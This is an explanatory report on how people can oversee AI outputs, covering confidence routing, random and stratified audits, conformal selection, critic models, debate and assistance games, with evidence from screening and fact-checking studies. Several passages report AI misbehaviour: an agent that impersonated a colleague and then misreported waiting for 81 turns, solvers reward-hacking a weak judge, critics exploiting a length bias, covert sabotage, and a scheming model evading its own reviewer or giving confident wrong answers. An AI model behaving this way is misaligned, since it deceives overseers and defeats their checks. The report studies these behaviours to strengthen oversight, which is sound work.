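A score can also determine how many people check an item. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half the women, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

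Earlier analyses found that the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, which include interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are the closest thing to a count of misses. The table combines their figures with the detection rates in *Augmentation or erosion?* and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*:

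| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This is strong evidence that a score can save expert time without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that the software prevented interval cancers. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) describes the interval-cancer rate as reduced, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and it did.

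The rise in sensitivity does not by itself show that screening missed fewer cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, and MASAI did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

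Because the software both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The marks may have helped a single radiologist find what two would have missed without them. Every mammogram also had at least one human reader, even when a low score reduced the number from two to one, so the trial doesn't support leaving low-risk outputs unread.

Many of the interval cancers would also have been read only once. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined how the version of the software used in MASAI scored a separate group of women. That version gave the top score of 10 to 87% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 94% and left the second unchanged. Some interval cancers are invisible or absent at the time of screening,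 so no reader could find them. But any that a second reader could have found would have had only one reading if they scored below 10.

England began a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

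### Errors that raise no flag

Rules based on confidence all miss confident errors, which are still common in 2026 models. When Li and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers, 25% to 41% of GPT-6 Astra's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9. JEV did better, at 12% to 21%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on hard questions with images, and every model was overconfident on average. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 60 points for the worst model.

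A model that is reliable on most tasks can be confidently wrong on one. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had JEV label texts for 18 tasks, such as detecting hate speech or judging political ideology. On the typical task, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right 82% of the time. On one task, recognising empathy in online support conversations, such labels were right only 38% of the time, and someone could have got 37% without reading the text. The researchers could not have discovered this from the scores alone, but they had human labels for every task.

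A second model may catch some confident errors, but models often make the same mistakes. In a comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, cited by Li and colleagues, three inexpensive AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. The organisation therefore has to check some outputs that no signal flags.

### Auditing the unflagged outputs

The most straightforward way is to check a random sample. In the running example, 8,860 outputs a day go through unflagged and 40 of them are wrong, or 0.45%. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 of these at random each day:

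1. On an average day she finds 0.45 errors, and on 64% of days she finds none.
2. A day without errors proves little. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. For *n* = 100 that is 3%, which would allow up to 266 wrong outputs a day.
3. After 20 working days she has checked 2,000 outputs and found about nine errors. The true rate is then probably between 0.2% and 0.9%, or 18 to 76 wrong outputs a day.

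At the speed of Google DeepMind's raters on ordinary sentences, an audit of 100 checks takes four hours, which is most of the overseer's checking time for the day. It corrects very few errors, about one every two days, but it is useful for measuring how many get past the threshold. She can learn from it, for example, that 200 errors get through each day when everyone believed the number was 40. The organisation could run a large audit when it changes the model or the prompt, and a small one otherwise.

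A stratified audit divides the outputs into groups first and samples each one separately. The groups can be ranges of confidence, topics or levels of harm. Suppose that each day 1,860 unflagged outputs score just above the threshold and 7,000 score well above it. Over a month, the reviewer audits 400 of the borderline outputs and finds six errors (1.5%), then audits 600 of the confident ones and finds one (0.17%). The estimated number of wrong outputs a day is

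$$1{,}860 \times 0.015 + 7{,}000 \times 0.0017 \approx 40$$

If she had pooled the results without weighting them, seven errors in 1,000 checks would have given an estimate of 62 errors a day. That is too high because she deliberately checked more heavily where errors were more common. The weighted estimate doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, since it uses them only to form the groups.

The accuracy of an audit depends a good deal on how the organisation divides the checks between confidence groups. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which was right on 80.5% of a large set of questions. With 200 checks split equally among the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points. Splitting them in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so the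 proportional split was slightly better than random sampling, while the equal split was worse because it used too many checks on small groups.

When an audit covers several tasks, there is also a case for favouring some of them. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from a classical rule that gives each task a number of human checks proportional to

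$$\sqrt{\frac{w\,A}{c}}$$

where *w* is the task's importance, *c* the cost of a check and *A* the variation in people's answers that the AI can't predict. A task that is four times as important gets twice as many checks. The values of *A* are unknown at the start, so their method learns them as the checks come in. On a real survey with 68 questions, it matched the precision of an even split with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. In artificial data with larger differences between tasks, it saved up to 22.7%. An even split is good enough unless the tasks differ a lot.

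Using an AI judge in an audit may not reduce the number of human checks, because people have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of a model and a judge on text questions. Measuring the judge took fewer human checks than auditing the model directly in only six of those pairs, and in no pair on questions with images, because many judges accepted wrong answers too readily. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5, yet using it would have required four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

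No affordable audit will find a disaster that happens once in 100,000 outputs. For such cases, the organisation has to choose which outputs to review by how much harm an error could do, for example by requiring a separate check on every payment above a certain size, however confident the AI is.

### Conformal selection

Conformal selection is a way of choosing the threshold so that the error rate among unread outputs stays below a chosen limit α on average. It works with any score, calibrated or not. The organisation first has people grade a random sample of *n* past outputs. For each new output *j*, software then calculates

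$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of wrong graded outputs that score at least as high as } j}{n+1}$$

A small *p* means that wrong outputs rarely score this high. Software sorts the *m* new outputs from the highest score to the lowest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th output satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha\,k}{m}$$

The top *k* outputs go through unread, and the rest go to a person.

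Suppose the organisation will accept errors in 0.5% of the outputs that nobody reads. It has graded 5,000 past outputs, of which 100 were wrong, and 20 of those scored above the existing threshold. For the 8,860 unflagged outputs, *p* is 21/5,001, or 0.42%. The limit is 0.5% × 8,860/10,000, or 0.44%. The existing threshold passes, so at least 8,860 outputs can go unread. If the organisation had graded only 500 outputs, with two wrong ones above the threshold, *p* would be 0.60% and the threshold would fail. A smaller sample makes the method send more outputs to the reviewer.

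The guarantee has several conditions:

- The graded outputs and the new ones must come from the same process, so that any of them could equally well have turned up in either group. A new model, a changed prompt or a different mix of questions breaks this.
- The grades must be right.
- The developer must fix the scoring method before seeing these grades.

It is also an average over many batches, so a particular day can be worse. It covers all the unread outputs together, so the errors could all concern one topic or include the most harmful ones. It sets no limit on the queue either, so if the score ranks outputs badly, nearly everything goes to the reviewer.

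The 5,000 grades would take about 200 hours at the raters' speed, and a new model would require new grades. The reviewer's daily decisions are a poor substitute because she mostly sees flagged outputs, which are not a random sample.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, address this problem with a system called CARE. It uses each human decision to correct the AI on similar cases and to update the threshold. It also weights past decisions to account for how the system selected them. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods they compared it with.

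CARE's guarantee still assumes that cases come independently from one unchanging source and that the person is always right. The second assumption is especially doubtful. If the reviewer corrects only 60% of the 160 flagged errors in the running example, a system that treats her decisions as ground truth will count the other 64 as correct.

### Making flags easier to handle

The organisation can also change how it presents flags, most easily by merging repeats. If the same output appears 30 times, the reviewer should decide once. Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when more of them were repeats, though this is only a correlation. The risk of merging is that one mistaken decision applies to all 30 copies.

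Grouping flags by cause can further reduce how many a person has to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A system that flagged each of those turns would produce 81 flags with one cause, so a single flag pointing to the renamed account would be more useful.

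That pattern seems to be common. In 95 failed runs that a language model analysed for the study, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and its effect became visible much later. A reviewer who sees a flag only on the final output has to work backwards to find the cause.

Grouping is less safe when the flags merely look alike. Suppose 200 flags concern questions that fit two topics, and the reviewer checks ten of them and finds no errors. If 14% of the 200 are real errors, as in the whole queue, she had a 22% chance of finding none in ten, and dismissing the group would mean missing 28 errors. Checking 40 would reduce the chance of finding none to well under 1%.

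An automated first check can remove flags before a person sees them. Suppose a second model clears 70% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of the real errors. The queue shrinks from 1,140 flags to 438, and the share that are real errors rises from 14% to 33%. At 14.2 checks an hour, the work falls from 80 hours to 31, but 16 more errors go unseen.

Tests of such arrangements have mostly used a stronger model, not a person, for the second stage. Li and colleagues used JEV's judgments where its confidence was high and sent the other 31% of comparisons to GPT-6. This was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the cost. Ibrahim and Zaki found that a similar arrangement matched or beat the stronger model alone at a quarter to half of its cost. On two new, harder sets of comparisons, though, Li and colleagues had to send 74% to GPT-6 to match its accuracy, which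 saved only a quarter of the cost.

For agents, a first check could look for evidence that the agent has overlooked. In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. According to the analysis, an independent check that read the record could have reached most of these errors. The study covered only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms such a check would raise in successful ones.

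Some designs ask the reviewer for her own judgement before showing her the AI's, in the hope that she will examine the item properly instead of looking for reasons to agree. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes this practice in its account of good reliance on AI, but only as a proposal. The fact-checking experiment suggests that the gain may be small. People who saw the AI's probability spent about 8% less time on each statement, but the researchers estimated that this made their own evidence only 0.1 points less accurate. Optimally combining people's assessments with the AI's was also not significantly better than the best of the five policies (75.3% compared with 74.9%), although people had made those assessments after seeing the AI's probability.

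Answering first doesn't stop people from changing a correct answer either. The physicians who used CORA answered first and still gave up about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted. Answering first also makes the reviewer work through every item without help, so it makes most sense for a small number of important cases where she knows things the AI doesn't.

Planted errors show whether anyone is really checking the flags. Suppose the organisation hides 50 known errors in the reviewer's queue over a month and she corrects 35. She is catching about 70% of errors of that kind, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The organisation can also use this rate to adjust the audit's error count. If she catches 70% of errors and found nine among 2,000 unflagged outputs, the sample probably contained about 13.

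The 50 checks take about three and a half hours at the rate for doubtful outputs, and the organisation has to keep planted errors from reaching real users. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because if they are easier to spot, the reviewer will look more careful than she is. In the translation experiment, planted errors revealed a benefit of highlights that the quality ratings had barely shown.

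## Can scalable oversight rely on people acting on model uncertainty?

Scalable oversight can rely on people acting on model uncertainty only where the model's uncertainty points to its errors and people judge those cases better than the model does. The measured gains so far are small. Sending a model's least certain judgements to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, and by 0.4 points in a later study with more varied tasks.

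Google DeepMind's researchers use the term "amplified oversight" for the part of scalable oversight that deals with outputs too hard for people to judge unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the first line of defence against misaligned AI and lists uncertainty estimation among the techniques that could strengthen the researchers' defences. They don't plan to rely on people alone, because a system becomes harder to supervise the more its abilities exceed the overseer's.

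### What each scheme asks of a person

The simplest scheme is routing by confidence, in which an AI rater judges every output and people judge the ones it is unsure about. A critic model lists possible flaws in another model's output, and a person accepts or dismisses them. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. In an assistance game, the AI doesn't fully know what the person wants, so it has a reason to ask before acting.

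| Scheme | What the person receives | How the volume grows |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by confidence | Outputs that an AI rater is unsure about | With the number of outputs and the share below the threshold |
| Critics | A list of possible flaws in an output | With the number of outputs and how readily the critic reports a flaw |
| Debate | Arguments for two opposing answers | With the number of questions, but in theory only slowly with their difficulty |
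| Assistance games | Questions about what she wants | With the number of agents and the vagueness of their instructions |

A critic's or debater's objection does the same job as a low score, since it tells the person where to look. All four schemes therefore need much the same conditions to improve on the AI alone:

- The AI's errors gather where there is a sign of doubt.
- People do better than the AI on those cases.
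- People have enough time to examine them.
- The display doesn't mislead them.

For routing, the gain is easy to calculate. If the AI alone has accuracy *A*, and people take over a share *q* of the items, on which they are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, then

$$\text{accuracy} = A + q\,(h-m)$$

### Sending doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested these conditions on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study took the majority label as correct.

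The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers, which left about 33 per sentence. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. Separately, 475 people recruited online judged the same sentences without help.

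The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%. Letting several people vote on each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%, still well below the AI's. But overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the people's vote replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the vote 71.3%, so the formula gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points.

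The AI erred more often when its confidence was low, but about 125 of its roughly 236 errors were confident ones that nobody reviewed. The other 111 or so were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. Even if people had judged all 280 correctly, accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

The vote also needed about 1,540 ratings, an average of 5.5 for each of the 280 sentences. One reviewer making 80 checks a day would need about 19 days to do this, and would get about 30 more sentences judged correctly. One rating per sentence would gain more per day of work. In the next wave of the study, unaided individuals were right on 67.3% of the same sentences, which would mean about 19 more correct judgments for three or four days' work.

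Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high for new ones. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten conditions with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help. Eight saw different selections from the AI's work: its search results, the quotations it had picked as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The last saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

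These are the results for the 280 doubtful sentences in five of the conditions. Where there are three figures, the last two show how people did when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong:

| What people saw | Right overall | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | | |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
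| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | | |

(The 45% is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.)

Only the display of search results with evidence significantly improved accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but hurt them so much when the AI was wrong that little of the gain remained.

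Showing the verdict with a confidence score also made people significantly worse when the AI was wrong. The score on these sentences was never above 62%, not much better than a coin toss, yet people still followed the verdict too often. With the verdict alone, the drop was smaller and could be due to chance. The two drops were too similar to prove that the score itself caused the harm.

Evidence probably helped because the AI can find a relevant quotation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who sees only the quotation does less searching but has to reach her own verdict. Search results alone may have left her with too much to sort through. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the search results.

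The benefit of evidence is less certain than it looks, though. The researchers compared nine displays with no help, and if those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong by luck would be about one in five. They also repeated some conditions with a bonus that doubled the pay of people who got at least 80% right. Evidence again came out ahead, 72.4% to 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the reasoning and verdict.

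In a further round, 264 people saw the search results and evidence, and several rated each sentence. Their vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought accuracy over all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%. That is two points above the 89.3% from unaided people, but the comparison isn't quite fair because anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in this one, so many of the raters had practised.

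### What practice changed

Practice improved the raters' unaided judgment. In a later wave, individual raters working without help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% and slightly better than the earlier group that had seen evidence. Routing with their unaided votes gave 90.3% accuracy overall. Adding evidence gave 90.5%, no significant improvement, and adding everything, including the confidence score, gave 88.9%.

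The full display cut individual raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. More accurate raters lose more by following an AI that is right only 60.5% of the time. If a rater who started at 74.1% adopted the AI's verdict on a random 30% of sentences and judged the rest herself, her accuracy would fall by about four points, which matches the observed drop. A rater who started at 67.3% would lose only two.

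An organisation that tests a display on new recruits could therefore harm the same people a few months later. Every display also made people take longer per sentence. Training reviewers may be a better use of money than giving them more to read, at least on a task like this one, where practice alone brought accuracy within about a point of the best assisted result.

### Other tasks and a newer model

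Fact-checking suits this approach because the AI's confidence was informative and anyone can search the web. Jain also led a follow-up with harder and more varied tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026). The researchers gave 1,886 questions from nine datasets to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people. The questions covered expert science, long documents, general facts and detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

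The researchers excluded one dataset that the AI found too easy and tested routing on 952 of the remaining questions. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and the people's vote was correct on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone.

On 8.9% of the questions, or about 85, the people were right and the AI was wrong. Software that sent exactly those questions to people would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The AI's confidence scores couldn't identify these questions, even after recalibration, because they were similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception tasks, the scores had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, so a low score there gave no useful reason to call in a person.

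People and AI also seemed to notice different things on those tasks. In a test of AI agents that secretly sabotage their work, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI spotted sabotage hidden in routine operations. Combining the two could be valuable if something other than the AI's confidence decided what each of them reviewed.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. But the AI alone scored 37.7%, and people improved significantly only on questions it got right. The other method had the AI split each question into parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This did not help with deception questions, because the AI split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none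 of the parts covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

The participants were members of the public, and experts might add far more on the science questions. The study was also much too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. It is better evidence that confidence scores can miss people's strengths than that those strengths don't exist.

### Critics that list flaws

A critic model's comments can show the reviewer what may be wrong, which a score can't do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4 that attached comments to quoted passages of code. To train it, contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and then ranked critiques of the altered code.

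The researchers found that a critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also reports more trivial or imaginary ones. They controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted quality} + k \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A larger *k* gives a longer critique that identifies more real flaws but also more spurious ones. The usual setting produced four highlighted passages on average. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help human reviewers most.

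CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews included fewer spurious flaws than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unaided contractors. The assisted contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly filtered out false alarms.

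That filtering takes time. Contractors needed a median of about 50 minutes to write a review, even for short pieces of code, so 5.6 hours of checking would allow six or seven reviews. Some contractors also lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and more time would not entirely fix that.

CriticGPT could also find problems that a first reviewer had missed. The researchers ran it on training answers that one person had rated flawless, and asked people to look again where it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated flawless-rated answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked the answers in the first group, and its comments may have talked some reviewers into a lower rating.

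OpenAI's later code reviewer makes a more definite choice between real and spurious flaws. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, so they accept some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to be worth its cost to the reader. If *p* is the chance that a comment is right, *S* the cost that a correct comment saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the extra damage from a false alarm, the expected value is

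$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose catching a real flaw now saves an hour of repair later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. The comment is worth showing if it has more than a 15% chance of being right. For a stylistic quibble that saves six minutes, the chance must exceed 91%.

This rule applies only when a person reads the comments. During training, other software uses the critic's output, and Trębacz and colleagues prefer an over-sensitive critic there because false alarms do little harm.

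By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. An edit doesn't prove that a comment was right, but developers found many of them worth acting on. Developers can keep up at this scale because each handles only the comments on her own code, while a central team would be overwhelmed.

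### Debate before a human judge

Debate is an attempt to reduce how much the person has to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge needs to read in an ideal case:

1. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation with *s* steps.
2. The other, Bob, accepts the result or points to one step that he says is wrong.
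3. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks it against the two values that went into it.

It takes log₂ *s* bits to identify one of *s* steps, and three more to read the disputed value and its inputs. The judge therefore reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a calculation with a million steps that is about 23, and doubling its length adds only one. The proof assumes that an honest debater always finds the best reply and that the judge checks the disputed step correctly. The saving also applies to each question separately, so 10,000 debates still need 10,000 decisions.

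Experiments with people are less clear-cut, because real arguments seldom come down to one simple step. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after advice from one person. With AI, they were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, so debate brought no benefit. The models of the time argued badly for wrong answers, which made a dishonest AI adviser easier to detect. Dishonest human advisers, by contrast, deceived the judges 40% of the time.

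Newer models have done better as debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate (70.1%, up from 63.2%) but slightly less accurately after hearing from a single AI adviser (60.0%, down from 61.4%).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on little-known scientific and technical topics. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Debate clearly moved people toward the correct answers, but judging from the percentages, the group probably had about 92 people, and 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing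 for a group that size. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%, but it required several people to judge each question.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An organisation that replaces human judges with weaker models to save time can't assume it will get the same benefit from debate.

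Jain and colleagues' two opposing write-ups were a simple form of debate. People who saw them did worst of the ten groups, although not significantly worse than people without help. The debate did avoid over-reliance. Likely reasons for the poor result are that the debate gave people twice as much text as any other display, the AI had no training in arguing both sides, and people could search the web themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat consultancy when debaters quote from a passage the judge can't see, and that the gains have been smaller in areas such as mathematics and coding.

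Training may improve the debaters, but it also teaches them what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic, both using the same Gemini model. The solver answered mathematics problems, the critic argued against its solutions, and a weaker model judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With the critic, peak accuracy was about two points higher and lasted much longer.

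This worked only when the critic had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. No people served as judges, but a critic trained against people would probably find their weaknesses too, and writing long, confident objections is an obvious tactic to try.

### Agents that ask what people want

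Assistance games have one advantage over the other schemes, which is that a person is the authority on what she wants even if she knows less than the AI about chemistry or code. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference. But a person can still answer hastily or not have made up her mind.

The AI has to work out when a question is worth the civil servant's time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes into account the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help. In the simplest case, the rule is the same as for checking an output: the agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the burden of the question. Suppose an agent is drafting a briefing for her and is 80% sure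 that it is for the minister and not for a committee. A wrong guess would mean 30 minutes of rewriting, so the expected loss is six minutes and a two-minute question is worthwhile. If the agent puts its confidence at 98%, it calculates an expected loss of 36 seconds and doesn't ask, even if it misreads one request in five. She gets no warning when the agent is confidently wrong about her wishes, just as she gets none when it is confidently wrong about facts.

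How much a scheme penalises questions matters too. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, scores them by dividing accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time and never asks scores 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.79 for a robot that is right 95% of the time but asks a question every five steps. This measure may suit a robot fetching cutlery, but it counts every error equally, so it would be a poor guide for an agent that can delete a database.

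When several agents are working, the right time to ask depends on more than how uncertain each one is. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes one coding agent that needs to know which time zone defines a business day and another that needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. An agent that can carry on with other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. It can also keep looking for the answer itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds.

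The paper proves that no ranking computed separately for each agent always gives the best order for answering questions. Its method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another, and in simulations it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The simulations assume the person's answers are always correct, however many she has already given.

That assumption matters in any assistance game because the AI learns from how people respond. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that these games remove a reason for the AI to deceive people, since it succeeds by doing what they really want rather than by winning their approval. But the AI needs a model of human behaviour, and earlier models could differ a lot from real people. If the model assumes that the overseer reads every request, the AI will treat an approval she clicked without reading as evidence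 of what she wants.

### Will the person's job get easier?

Optimists expect people to receive only a few well-chosen cases. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count of how OpenAI filters 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, and the other three reached the user, who would have been asked to approve all 720 under manual approval.

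A person with three requests to review has plenty of time to think about each one. But the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's artificial tests, so about one in ten would have gone ahead without anybody seeing it. The agent still did much better than Anthropic's testers did when they had to approve commands themselves.

Better models can also ease the trade-off between catching real flaws and reporting spurious ones. OpenAI's code reviewer did better on both when it used GPT-5.1-Codex with access to the whole codebase than when it used an ordinary GPT-5. The case for better calibration is weaker. Xu and colleagues recalibrated their scores and gained almost nothing, because they needed a score that ranked the errors lower.

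Sceptics reply that the same progress leaves people less to add. In fact-checking, the estimated benefit of routing cases to people nearly vanished with GPT-5.6 Sol. The cases that remain after filtering will also tend to be the hardest and may take longer to check, and cutting the queue to three a day doesn't help if each case takes a specialist a week. Jain and colleagues' study doesn't show that the remaining cases take longer. Its raters were slower when they saw only the less certain sentences, but most of them also had material from the AI to read, and later raters were no faster on the full set. These objections have less force for questions about what people want, because people still have the answers even when the AI is more capable.

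Warnings often come from the system under supervision, and this is the hardest problem to solve by filtering. Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. OpenAI has found no clear sign of this, but it can't measure it directly. Its automatic approval system isn't meant to stop a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the restricted environment, where the reviewing agent doesn't review actions.

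Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny, even though it has the information needed to identify them as wrong. A threshold on the system's confidence would never send those answers to a person. Random audits could select some of them because they don't depend on the system's cooperation, but the auditor would still need a way to recognise the error.
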